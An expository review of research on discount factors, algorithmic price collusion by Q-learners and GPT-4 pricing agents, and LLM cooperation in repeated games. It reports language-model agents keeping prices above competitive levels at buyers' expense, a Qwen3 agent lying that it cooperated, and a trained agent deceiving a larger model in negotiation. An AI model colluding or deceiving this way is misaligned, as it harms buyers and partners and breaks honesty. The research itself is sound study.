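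(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 per cent under competition and 100 per cent under monopoly pricing. After training, it averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the combination, and 85 per cent in the combination examined most closely. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so two firms can reach 85 per cent by each charging about 1.77, 20 per cent above the competitive price.

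To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained learners to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its price in the next period. Both then gradually raised their prices to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the learner that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

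The clearest evidence comes from small forced cuts, after which both learners dropped their prices below the forced level before raising them again. If prices had just been drifting back to their usual level, they would have started to rise at once. The learners never used grim trigger, which exploration would soon have set off by accident.

Collusion became weaker with more firms but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. By contrast, people in early laboratory experiments often colluded in pairs, rarely in groups of three, and almost never in larger groups. The algorithms also colluded when one firm's costs were half the other's. The profit gain in that case was 76 per cent, and the less efficient firm got more than its share of the extra profit. Learners that train together can apparently learn to divide the gains in a way that no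 designer has specified.

### The effect of γ on collusion

When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. A gain of 16 per cent is close to competition, since learners that rounded the competitive price up to the next available price would gain about 12 per cent. The decline began well above the grim trigger threshold of 0.4, so collusion weakened while it was still an equilibrium.

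As γ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, although less patient sellers should compete harder. The gain fell as γ came very close to 1. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise at low γ to its effect on learning. In their approximation, a new reward has a weight of α(1 − γ) relative to the values already in the table. At a learning rate of 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 for γ = 0.95 and 0.15, twenty times as much, for γ = 0. Very impatient learners may therefore overwrite their experience too quickly to find the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues attribute the fall near 1 to a known weakness of Q-learning at such values.

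It is hard to predict an algorithm's γ from the firm's patience. A firm that discounts profits by 5 per cent a year has a γ of about 0.95 if it changes prices annually, but about 0.9999 if it changes them daily. An engineer might well choose a lower γ because the algorithm learns better with it, and in this market that could also lead to more collusion.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

High prices can also result from poor learning. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners that chose how much to produce kept output low, which raises prices. But output was even lower when the learners had no memory and ignored the future. As with the memoryless agents in the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment does not explain this restraint. Whether high prices come from poor learning or from the threat of punishment matters in practice because a firm whose algorithm is missing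 an easy profit will probably replace it, or lose business to a competitor that undercuts it.

Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that their result is different. Their learners priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory. With memory, about half of the pairs in the main experiment reached a Nash equilibrium. Averaged over all pairs, a learner's strategy earned 0.2 per cent less than the best reply to its rival. If the rival never reacted, a firm could raise its profit by about 9 per cent by undercutting a shared price of 1.77, which is far more than the learners were missing on average.

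Another objection is that these Q-learners revise only the entry for the price they charged in each period, so their estimates for other prices can be badly out of date. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied how the design of the algorithm affects prices. They found, as Fish and colleagues report, that telling Q-learners that demand slopes downward can change the outcome substantially. A learner with this information can draw conclusions about prices it did not charge.

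The extreme case is a learner that updates its estimates for all prices at once, by working out what each would have earned against the rival's last price. If it also ignores the future, it next chooses the price that would have earned the most. Simultaneous updating therefore leads short-sighted sellers to compete. Two such sellers starting at 1.92 would move to 1.66, then 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, approaching the competitive price of 1.47.

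The outcome with patient sellers is less clear. To value a price correctly, they must also know how the rival would respond to it later, which they can't work out from the demand formula. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners that updated both actions cooperated less than those that updated one, so the objection probably applies to patient sellers too, at least to some extent. It limits the claim that learning algorithms in general collude, but it does not explain the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

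A more practical problem is that learning is slow. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' learners took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that long before then, profits rose above what random exploration could explain, and that firms can train algorithms in simulation before using them.

They tested the second reply by giving trained learners new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, which means most of the collusion depended on the particular partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. This recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, so training in advance shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

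### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show what happens when firms use commercial pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must disclose their prices, so a pricing program has access to what every rival charges.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in an article with the same title. They tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of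 stations had changes of this kind, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, reasoning that a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology whatever their local conditions. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

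Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins increased only if every station had adopted the software. According to Clark and Ershov, margins in those markets rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station had adopted it.

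In markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This difference is consistent with a strategy of punishing price cuts. Faster reactions alone would be weak evidence of that strategy, because they were one of the signs used to identify adopters, but it is harder to explain the difference between cuts and rises by how adopters were identified.

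The study doesn't establish that the programs learned to collude by themselves. Nobody outside the software companies knows how the programs work or what γ they use, if they have one. Two stations may also have bought the same program, and a supplier that pools its customers' data could coordinate their prices without the kind of learning seen in the simulations. Clark and Ershov note that there is no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any of the companies, and suggest that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. The field evidence makes it more likely that algorithms weaken competition in practice, but doesn't show how.

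### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first practicing for hundreds of thousands of periods. In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The agents couldn't communicate, and the researchers didn't mention collusion in the prompt or tell either agent that its rival was also a program.

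Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated this aim and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and profit was 28.6 per firm, a profit gain of about 55 per cent. The first prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When agents with different prompts competed, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

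The agents given the first prompt already had the information in the second. In a separate check, Fish and colleagues asked them whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and they answered yes 20 times out of 20. A seller can evidently understand demand and still keep its price high, so the objection about what Q-learners know is weaker when applied to language models.

The agents' notes suggest that concern about price wars was one reason. Few sentences in the notes mentioned price wars, but most of those that did were about avoiding them, and they were more common with the first prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, about a tenth of the gap between the competitive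 and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount.

It is less certain that the agents would have punished a price cut. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on the previous period's prices, and found that it tended to be higher when the rival's previous price was higher, especially with the first prompt. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But the response was small. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period.

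At a shared price of 1.80, a firm that cuts its price by 0.01 for one period gains about 0.36 points. Based on the estimated response, the rival's later cuts offset only about 0.11 points of that gain. This estimate is an average and may hide much harsher reactions to large cuts. Still, it suggests that the agents' expectation of a price war did more to keep prices up than actual retaliation did.

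In March and April 2025, the researchers tried a version of the second prompt that said earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, which they regard as a sign that the high prices are robust. However, an agent could follow this instruction perfectly and still collude, because a preference for earlier profit is compatible with any γ below 1, and even the monopoly price is an equilibrium for γ as low as about 0.4.

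Newer models also keep prices high, though less strongly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2. The profit gain was about 43 per cent, well above the competitive level but below GPT-4's with the same prompt. Their 2025 follow-up study also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in other models, including some from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series.

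Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing markets instead of raising prices together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier study in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets among themselves without communicating directly. Fish and colleagues report that in a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, agents could exchange messages and used them to collude.

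### Whose intention the algorithms miss

The agents in these experiments are set up to pursue long-run profit, and they do so rather well. The outcome is a failure only for people whose interests are missing from the reward, such as buyers, who want low prices. Buyers lose 39 points a period, but neither the Q-learner's update nor the language model's prompt includes that loss.

Competition law is meant to protect those buyers, but the algorithms can harm them without any firm breaking the law. Authorities usually look for explicit communication between firms, because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Clark and Ershov write that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not violate the law, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high.

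A seller's intent may also be narrower than the wording of the prompt. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants to earn as much as possible by competing fairly, and who first asks the model whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it answered that it would not. The merchant could then delegate pricing in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. But the merchant would have little incentive to look for collusion, since it earns more at those prices.

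Correction therefore has to come from outside the firm. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain a suspect algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov propose similar tests before firms start using their algorithms. For language models, an authority would also have to test the exact prompt, since a few sentences in it can change prices considerably.

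Such a test must also distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. Two of Calvano and colleagues' learners were charging 1.78. When one cut its price, the other lowered its own to about 1.54. If the cut was to 1.60, a competitive firm considering only its next sale would have charged about 1.53, so the size of the response doesn't identify collusion. The learners also responded just as strongly to much smaller cuts, and both then raised their prices to 1.78 again, which is better evidence of collusion.

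## Language-model agents told how much the future counts

Fish and colleagues' pricing agents hardly changed their prices when the prompt said that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, but that instruction contained no number. A prompt can also state γ exactly. In general, a language model can come to act patiently in three ways:

- **Prompt.** The user states a discount factor, or the chance that the game ends after each round. The model's weights stay the same.
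- **Fine-tuning.** The designer trains the model further, rewarding it for its discounted return over whole games.
- **Disposition.** The model already tends to cooperate, or to give weight to later rewards, because of its earlier training.

All three can produce the same cooperative moves, so researchers have to change the number, the description of the game or the training to tell them apart.

### A discount factor in the prompt

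In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had groups of nine agents play a donation game. In each round, a donor chose whether to give up 1 point so that a recipient would gain 5. Agents alternated between the two roles, and no pair met twice, so a recipient could never give points to its donor in return. Instead, the recipient published a message, which the researchers call gossip, about the donor's choice. All later partners could read it.

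Zhu and colleagues' prompt described each agent as self-interested, rational and "far-sighted", and told it to maximise its discounted reward at a stated γ. If agents donate only to others with no reported defection, donating is worthwhile when γ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here. The same condition applies in Geng and colleagues' model with fully visible reputations. Zhu and colleagues tried one value below this threshold, 0.1, and two above it, 0.5 and 0.99.

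The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative, averaged over five runs.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99, no gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode (2025) | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 1 | 97 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode (2025) | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
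| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 24 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 50 | 62 | 60 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 36 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini came closest to the theory. They almost never cooperated below the threshold and nearly always did at 0.99. GPT-4o mini cooperated regardless of the number it was given. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated least at 0.5, which no threshold can explain. For Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini, the standard errors are often around 20 points, so only large differences are meaningful.

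Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do. The cleanest comparison is between the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1. They differ most at γ = 0.1, where the model sometimes cooperated in non-thinking mode and never did in thinking mode. But Kimi K2, which the researchers also class as a reasoning model, cooperated about half the time at that value.

They call cooperation irrational when it is not in an agent's interest. At γ = 0.1, each GPT-4o mini donor would have gained by defecting. Yet the agents in these groups averaged a discounted return of 1.92, compared with 0 in the DeepSeek groups where nobody donated.

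### What gossip adds

Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated at γ = 0.99. Theory predicts no cooperation in this setting at any γ, because a donor's later partners could not find out what it had done.

Agents also need to expect that others will act on the messages. In another version, recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1. Cooperation among o4-mini agents fell from 98 to 20 per cent when the prompt did not say what the digits meant, and rose to 99 per cent when the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. The stated γ was 0.99 throughout. One o4-mini donor said it defected because signals without an agreed meaning could not enforce reciprocity.

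The researchers also added an agent that always defected and published nothing. The others cooperated with it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. So the gossip gave the agents some protection against a selfish newcomer, as well as a reason to cooperate with each other.

### How the models used the number

Each agent wrote a short justification for its choice. At γ = 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode wrote that the immediate saving outweighed the discounted loss of reputation. At γ = 0.5, it estimated that cooperating was worth about 2 points and defecting about −0.333.

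Both figures can be reproduced. An agent that alternates between paying 1 and receiving 5 gets (2.5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2. An agent that defects once, then goes back to donating but receives nothing in return, gets −0.25/(1 − 0.25) = −0.333. In its justification, the model therefore correctly tested a single departure using the payoffs in the prompt, although the prompt had suggested this test.

Other models did not fully work out the consequences of defecting. At γ = 0.99, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donor defected, reasoning that the game had no way for others to reward it or retaliate later, although gossip provided one. In a version where donors could also report on themselves, a Qwen3 donor acknowledged that reputation could sustain cooperation, then defected and claimed to have cooperated. It reasoned that nobody could punish it because it had no history yet. Qwen3 agents never cooperated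 in that version.

A model's written justification may not reflect what produced its choice. But in thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.1's choices changed with γ as its justifications imply, which makes the justifications more credible than they would be on their own.

### A stated chance that the game ends

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, stated γ as a probability. They ran tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma among ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two language models. Each tournament began with two copies of each player and had five phases, after which successful players gained copies. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a grim trigger threshold of 0.5.

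The prompt stated the chance that a match would end after each round. The percentages below are cooperation rates.

| Model | 10% chance of ending (γ = 0.9) | 25% (γ = 0.75) | 75% (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 81 | 80 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 63 | 47 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 88 | 87 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 85 | 77 | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly stopped cooperating when matches became too short to support it. Most matches in that tournament ended after one round, so Gemini made most of its choices before the co-player had done anything and was probably responding to the stated probability. Gemini's numbers grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o mini disappeared.

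Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were likely to end sooner. Match length may explain most of the increase. In long matches, the model cooperated only 16 per cent of the time after a co-player had exploited it, which lowered its average cooperation rate. In short matches, it rarely had the chance to retaliate.

Cooperation also depends on the co-players. In a separate tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini faced Claude 3 Haiku (2024), one adaptive algorithm and a random player. Their cooperation rates rose to 92.5 and 96 per cent, and Claude's was also 96. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so small differences between conditions could easily be due to chance.

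The models' explanations fit their behaviour. In the tournament with the 75 per cent chance, 146 of 148 sampled explanations by Gemini mentioned the horizon, compared with 3 of 10 by GPT-4o mini. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75 per cent chance but still cooperated, to build trust in case the game continued.

Newer models do not necessarily respond more to how long a game is likely to last. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.2 (2025), in social dilemmas such as public goods games. In repeated games, the probability that the game continued had little effect on how much the models cooperated, which agrees with an earlier result by Fontana and others for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Models given information about their co-players' reputations cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts.

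This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results. Their prompt made γ part of the agent's goal, whereas a continuation probability is a fact about the game, and the model has to work out why it matters. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did respond to a continuation probability, so the wording can't fully explain the conflict. The games and models also differed, and a response to γ with one model and game evidently does not carry over to others.

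### Fine-tuning on long-run reward

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models by self-play in three games. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They called its actions A and B and never named the game. They used a discount factor of γ = 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.5, where defection's basin of attraction is only about 0.06. Games lasted ten rounds, but they report that games of random length made no difference.

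Each agent was first trained to maximise its own discounted return with GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method that compares the return from each game with the average return from similar games. Models from the Qwen, Llama (2024) and Gemma (2025) families all ended in mutual defection, as small networks trained as independent learners usually do.

Piche and colleagues say the models had cooperative tendencies that training removed. Their evidence in the prisoner's dilemma is that rewards started above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. However, two players choosing at random would average 2.25, so starting above 1 doesn't show that the models were disposed to cooperate. The experiment does show that whatever cooperation they began with disappeared during ordinary training at a high γ.

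The third game, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If both tell the truth and the winner takes all ten coins, each player averages 50 points per round over many rounds. If both demand all ten, they get five each and average 27.5. After ordinary training at γ = 0.96, the models told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

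### Advantage alignment

LOLA would be too expensive for a language model because its computation grows with the square of the number of weights. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper learning-aware method, advantage alignment. An action's advantage is the amount by which its return exceeds what the agent would normally expect. To this quantity, which drives an ordinary policy-gradient update, advantage alignment adds the term

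βγ × (the co-player's advantage from the action) × (the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, discounted by how long ago they occurred),

where β sets the strength of the addition.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 4 for its co-player, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 2, the extra term is 0.45 × 4 × 1.8 = 3.24. Adding the agent's own advantage of −1 gives 2.24, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is −4.24, and the agent becomes less likely to help. The update therefore trains the agent to help a co-player when its own past advantages have been positive and to stop when they have been negative.

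In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) agents trained this way earned close to 3 points a round with each other, and without the extra term they earned 1. They also stopped cooperating with a constant defector after losing the first round. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Training | With an agent trained the same way | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
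|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of both rewards produces good partners that are easy to exploit, like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. Agents trained with advantage alignment lose little to a greedy agent. They also make greed a poor choice, since a greedy partner earns 30.0 with them and an unconditional cooperator earns 37.1. They still exploit the cooperator somewhat, earning 44.9 themselves.

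Two of the eight training runs in this game ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46. The researchers attribute the failures to unstable training, in which the model's language also deteriorated. All three runs with Olmo 3 7B (2025) broke down in the same way, so the positive results apply only to Qwen-2.5.

The most demanding test trained a new selfish agent against a fixed opponent. The new agent learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B (2025), which was set to a low reasoning effort. When the agent held scissors and its opponent held rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. GPT-5 nano (2025) was also vulnerable, in a single run. The new agent learned to cooperate with the agents trained with advantage alignment.

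However, the challenger was an independent learner, and a learning-aware one might have succeeded. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a 2025 method that language-model agents used to steer opponents into exploitable equilibria in simpler repeated games.

These experiments used a γ chosen from 0.9 and 0.96, but the effect of γ on cooperation was not reported, so they don't show what changing trained patience would do. At β = 0, every run became greedy even though γ was high, so the learning rule determined whether patient agents cooperated in these games.

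### Preference, instruction or recall

A model that cooperates when told that γ is 0.99 may itself prefer long-run reward, or it may be following the prompt or repeating the textbook lesson that patient players cooperate.

A fixed preference is the least likely explanation for the behavior of the models that responded most to γ. With the same weights, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode cooperated in every round when γ was 0.99 and in none when γ was 0.1. Behavior that changes completely with one number in the prompt is better described as following an instruction.

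GPT-4o mini, by contrast, cooperated in all rounds at γ = 0.1 in the donation game and in 96 per cent at γ = 0.25 in the prisoner's dilemma. Two research groups found the same tendency in different games, which suggests that earlier training disposed the model to cooperate. The importance of later rewards made no difference to this tendency, so it is not patience. The word "far-sighted" in Zhu and colleagues' prompt may have contributed to cooperation in the donation game, since it conflicts with a γ of 0.1.

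Such dispositions vary a great deal between models, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports in a comparison of providers and generations. They are hard to measure if the prompt doesn't specify the horizon. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers had originally described the game as having a known upper limit, which would make this cooperation irrational. But the models had never been told about the limit, so backward induction did not apply.

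Zhu and colleagues ran the same 36 rounds with γ = 0.99, but told agents either that the game would last exactly 36 rounds or that it would continue indefinitely. With gossip, cooperation by DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode was 0 per cent under the first description and 100 per cent under the second. The corresponding figures were 2 and 98 per cent for o4-mini, and 96 and 99 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The comparison is a useful control because it shows that a high γ alone isn't enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 or o4-mini cooperate.

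The models may still have been applying a textbook answer, because the prompt recommended backward induction for games of fixed length. In a separate test, the researchers removed these hints, but only from the indefinite game at γ = 0.99. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully, while Kimi K2's cooperation fell from 73 to 46 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick's from 94 to 58 per cent.

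Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models could not have relied on memorisation, because random endings and unfamiliar opponents make it impossible to look up the winning strategy. That rules out copying a complete solution, but the models could still have recalled the general rule that a short future favours defection, which is all that Gemini 2.5 Flash needed. The game was also easy to recognise, because the prompt gave the standard payoffs and asked for a C or a D.

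Disguising the game helps only partly. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions blue and yellow, and Piche and colleagues call them A and B, but both keep familiar payoffs. New labels can also bias the choice of action, and Piche and colleagues noticed that behaviour was sensitive to the format in which they asked for an action.

Changing the payoffs would be more informative. If donating gave the recipient 1.5 points instead of 5, the threshold in the donation game would rise from 0.2 to 0.67. A model that works out the consequences should stop donating at a stated γ of 0.5, while one that considers only whether γ sounds high would behave as before. DeepSeek-V3.1's correct figures at γ = 0.5 suggest it would pass this test in thinking mode.

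A similar experiment could separate the effects of stated and trained patience. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model, one with γ below the threshold and one with γ above it, and then give each copy the other's γ in its prompt. If each copy played according to the γ in its prompt, the prompt would have overridden its training. The fine-tuning would need a method such as advantage alignment, because ordinary training would probably leave both copies defecting.

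## When the encoded preference is not the intended one

A trained agent can fail to meet the objective that its designer, or the people affected, intended for it in two ways. The encoded preference, which consists of the reward function and the discount factor γ, may leave out part of that objective, or the learned behaviour may not follow from the encoded preference. The first happened with the pricing algorithms, which learned to make long-run profits but whose rewards left out the buyers' losses. The second happened with Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, where nearly all of them learned to defect even though the encoded preference gave good reason to cooperate.

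Raising γ changes only the encoded preference. This helps if that preference gave the future too little weight, but it can't add a missing interest to the reward, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to act on the preference.

### Patience that fits one game

Suppose a designer chooses γ = 0.5 for the students' game with R = 40. Against grim trigger, cooperating throughout is worth 80 points (40/0.5) and defecting is worth 75 (50 now and 25 in every later round). Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since γ is above the threshold of 0.40.

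The same agents then move to a setting where R = 32. Defecting is still worth 75, but cooperating is worth only 64, and the threshold is now 0.72. The designer still wants cooperation and has not changed γ, but the encoded preference now favors defection.

More patience helps somewhat here. Grim trigger is an equilibrium again when γ is above 0.72, and cooperation is also risk dominant when γ is above 0.82. But Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners mostly defected in this game even at γ = 0.95.

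Changing the time scale has the same effect as changing the payoffs. If each round takes ten steps instead of one, the agent discounts the next round by γ¹⁰, and the per-step thresholds rise to about 0.91 for R = 40 and 0.97 for R = 32. An agent with γ = 0.9, which is patient enough for both games when a round takes one step, is then too impatient for either.

### γ as a training setting

Engineers often choose γ to keep training stable, not to express how much the future should matter. A high γ makes returns noisier. If every reward contains independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted total is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly triples the standard deviation. This makes it harder to detect that an action gained a point. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Pong learners needed a high γ to respond to punishment, but training was unstable at such values.

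The learner's γ can therefore differ from the γ in the designer's measure of success. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with γ = 0.95 in prisoner's dilemmas of 150 rounds, but defined social welfare as the undiscounted sum of rewards. A reward 50 rounds away counts in full towards that sum but has only 8 per cent of its weight in training. This does little harm in their game, where the grim trigger threshold is 0.5. In a game with a threshold of 0.97, an engineer who lowered γ below it to stabilise training would also remove the incentive to cooperate. Raising γ can do harm too, as in Gathering, where more patient agents attacked more.

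If the agents know which round is the last, changing γ does nothing, because backward induction removes the incentive to cooperate even at γ = 1.

Training episodes usually have a fixed length, so cooperation can depend on whether agents can count rounds. Altmann and colleagues' agents could not, because they saw only the previous round's moves. If an engineer added a clock to what the agents see, perhaps to make returns easier to predict, the cooperative equilibria would disappear. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped cooperating in thinking mode when Zhu and colleagues' prompt stated the number of rounds.

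### Agents meant to ignore the future

A designer may also want an agent with no patience. For example, suppose a program recommends news articles and earns its reward by predicting what users will click. It can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The second method brings no immediate reward, so setting γ = 0 ought to rule it out.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learner trained with γ = 0 disregards future rewards. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. Krueger et al. distinguish between whether an incentive exists, meaning that the behaviour would improve performance, and whether the training procedure reveals it to the learner. Setting γ = 0 hides the incentive to change users but does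 not remove it.

Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot see. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next step, so cooperating is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.5. The agents have γ = 0, so they should defect. Unlike in most of the earlier experiments, cooperation is the failure in this test, because the agent gives up present reward for future reward.

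Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always passed. The update compares actions sampled from the current policy, and the previous action does not depend on which one the agent samples now. Defecting earns 0.5 more whatever the previous action was.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ = 0, but the learners often learned to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short.

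One reason is that selection compares agents over more than one step. An agent that has been cooperating collects the benefits of its earlier actions, so it can outscore a defector. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced selection with a second REINFORCE learner that maximised the sum of rewards over each interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Suppose five agents always cooperate and earn 0, and one switches to defection. It earns 0.5, because its previous action was cooperative, and the procedure copies it onto another agent. But each defector earns 0.5 only once, then gets −0.5, which is less than the cooperators earn, so they replace it. This explains how cooperation survives but not how it starts, since a lone cooperator among established defectors gets −1 and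 is the first to be replaced. Large populations probably help cooperation start because some of their randomly initialised policies are already strongly cooperative.

In these experiments, γ = 0 described only part of the encoded preference, because the selection procedure also favoured the survival of agents with good long-run results.

### A Q-learner that misjudges defection

Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail the same test without any selection between agents. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. Krueger and colleagues got this result only when they gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its first "previous action" to cooperation. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The failure may therefore be rare, but it persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

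The cause is a correlation between successive actions. The agents chose at random in 10 per cent of steps and otherwise took the action with the higher estimated value, so an agent that currently prefers to defect has usually just defected. About 95 per cent of its rewards for defecting are −0.5 and the rest are 0.5, for an average of −0.45, the value the researchers observed in the runs that passed. The same calculation for cooperating gives −0.95, close to the observed −0.92.

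In the runs that failed, both values stayed near −0.07. Whenever defection had the higher value, the agent switched to it, gained 0.5 once, and then received −0.5 repeatedly until cooperation had the higher value again. The agent attributed to its current defection a loss that its previous defection had caused. The memoryless pairs in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* behaved similarly. Soon after they switched to defection, its estimated value fell and they returned to cooperation.

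So the Q-learner's encoded preference was fully short-sighted, but the agent learned the wrong values. Raising γ would not correct either kind of failure. A γ above 0.5 would make cooperation the right choice under the encoded preference, which would move the agent further from what the designer intended.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. When an agent cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Similarly, cooperation mostly disappeared among Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners when they changed partners after every game.

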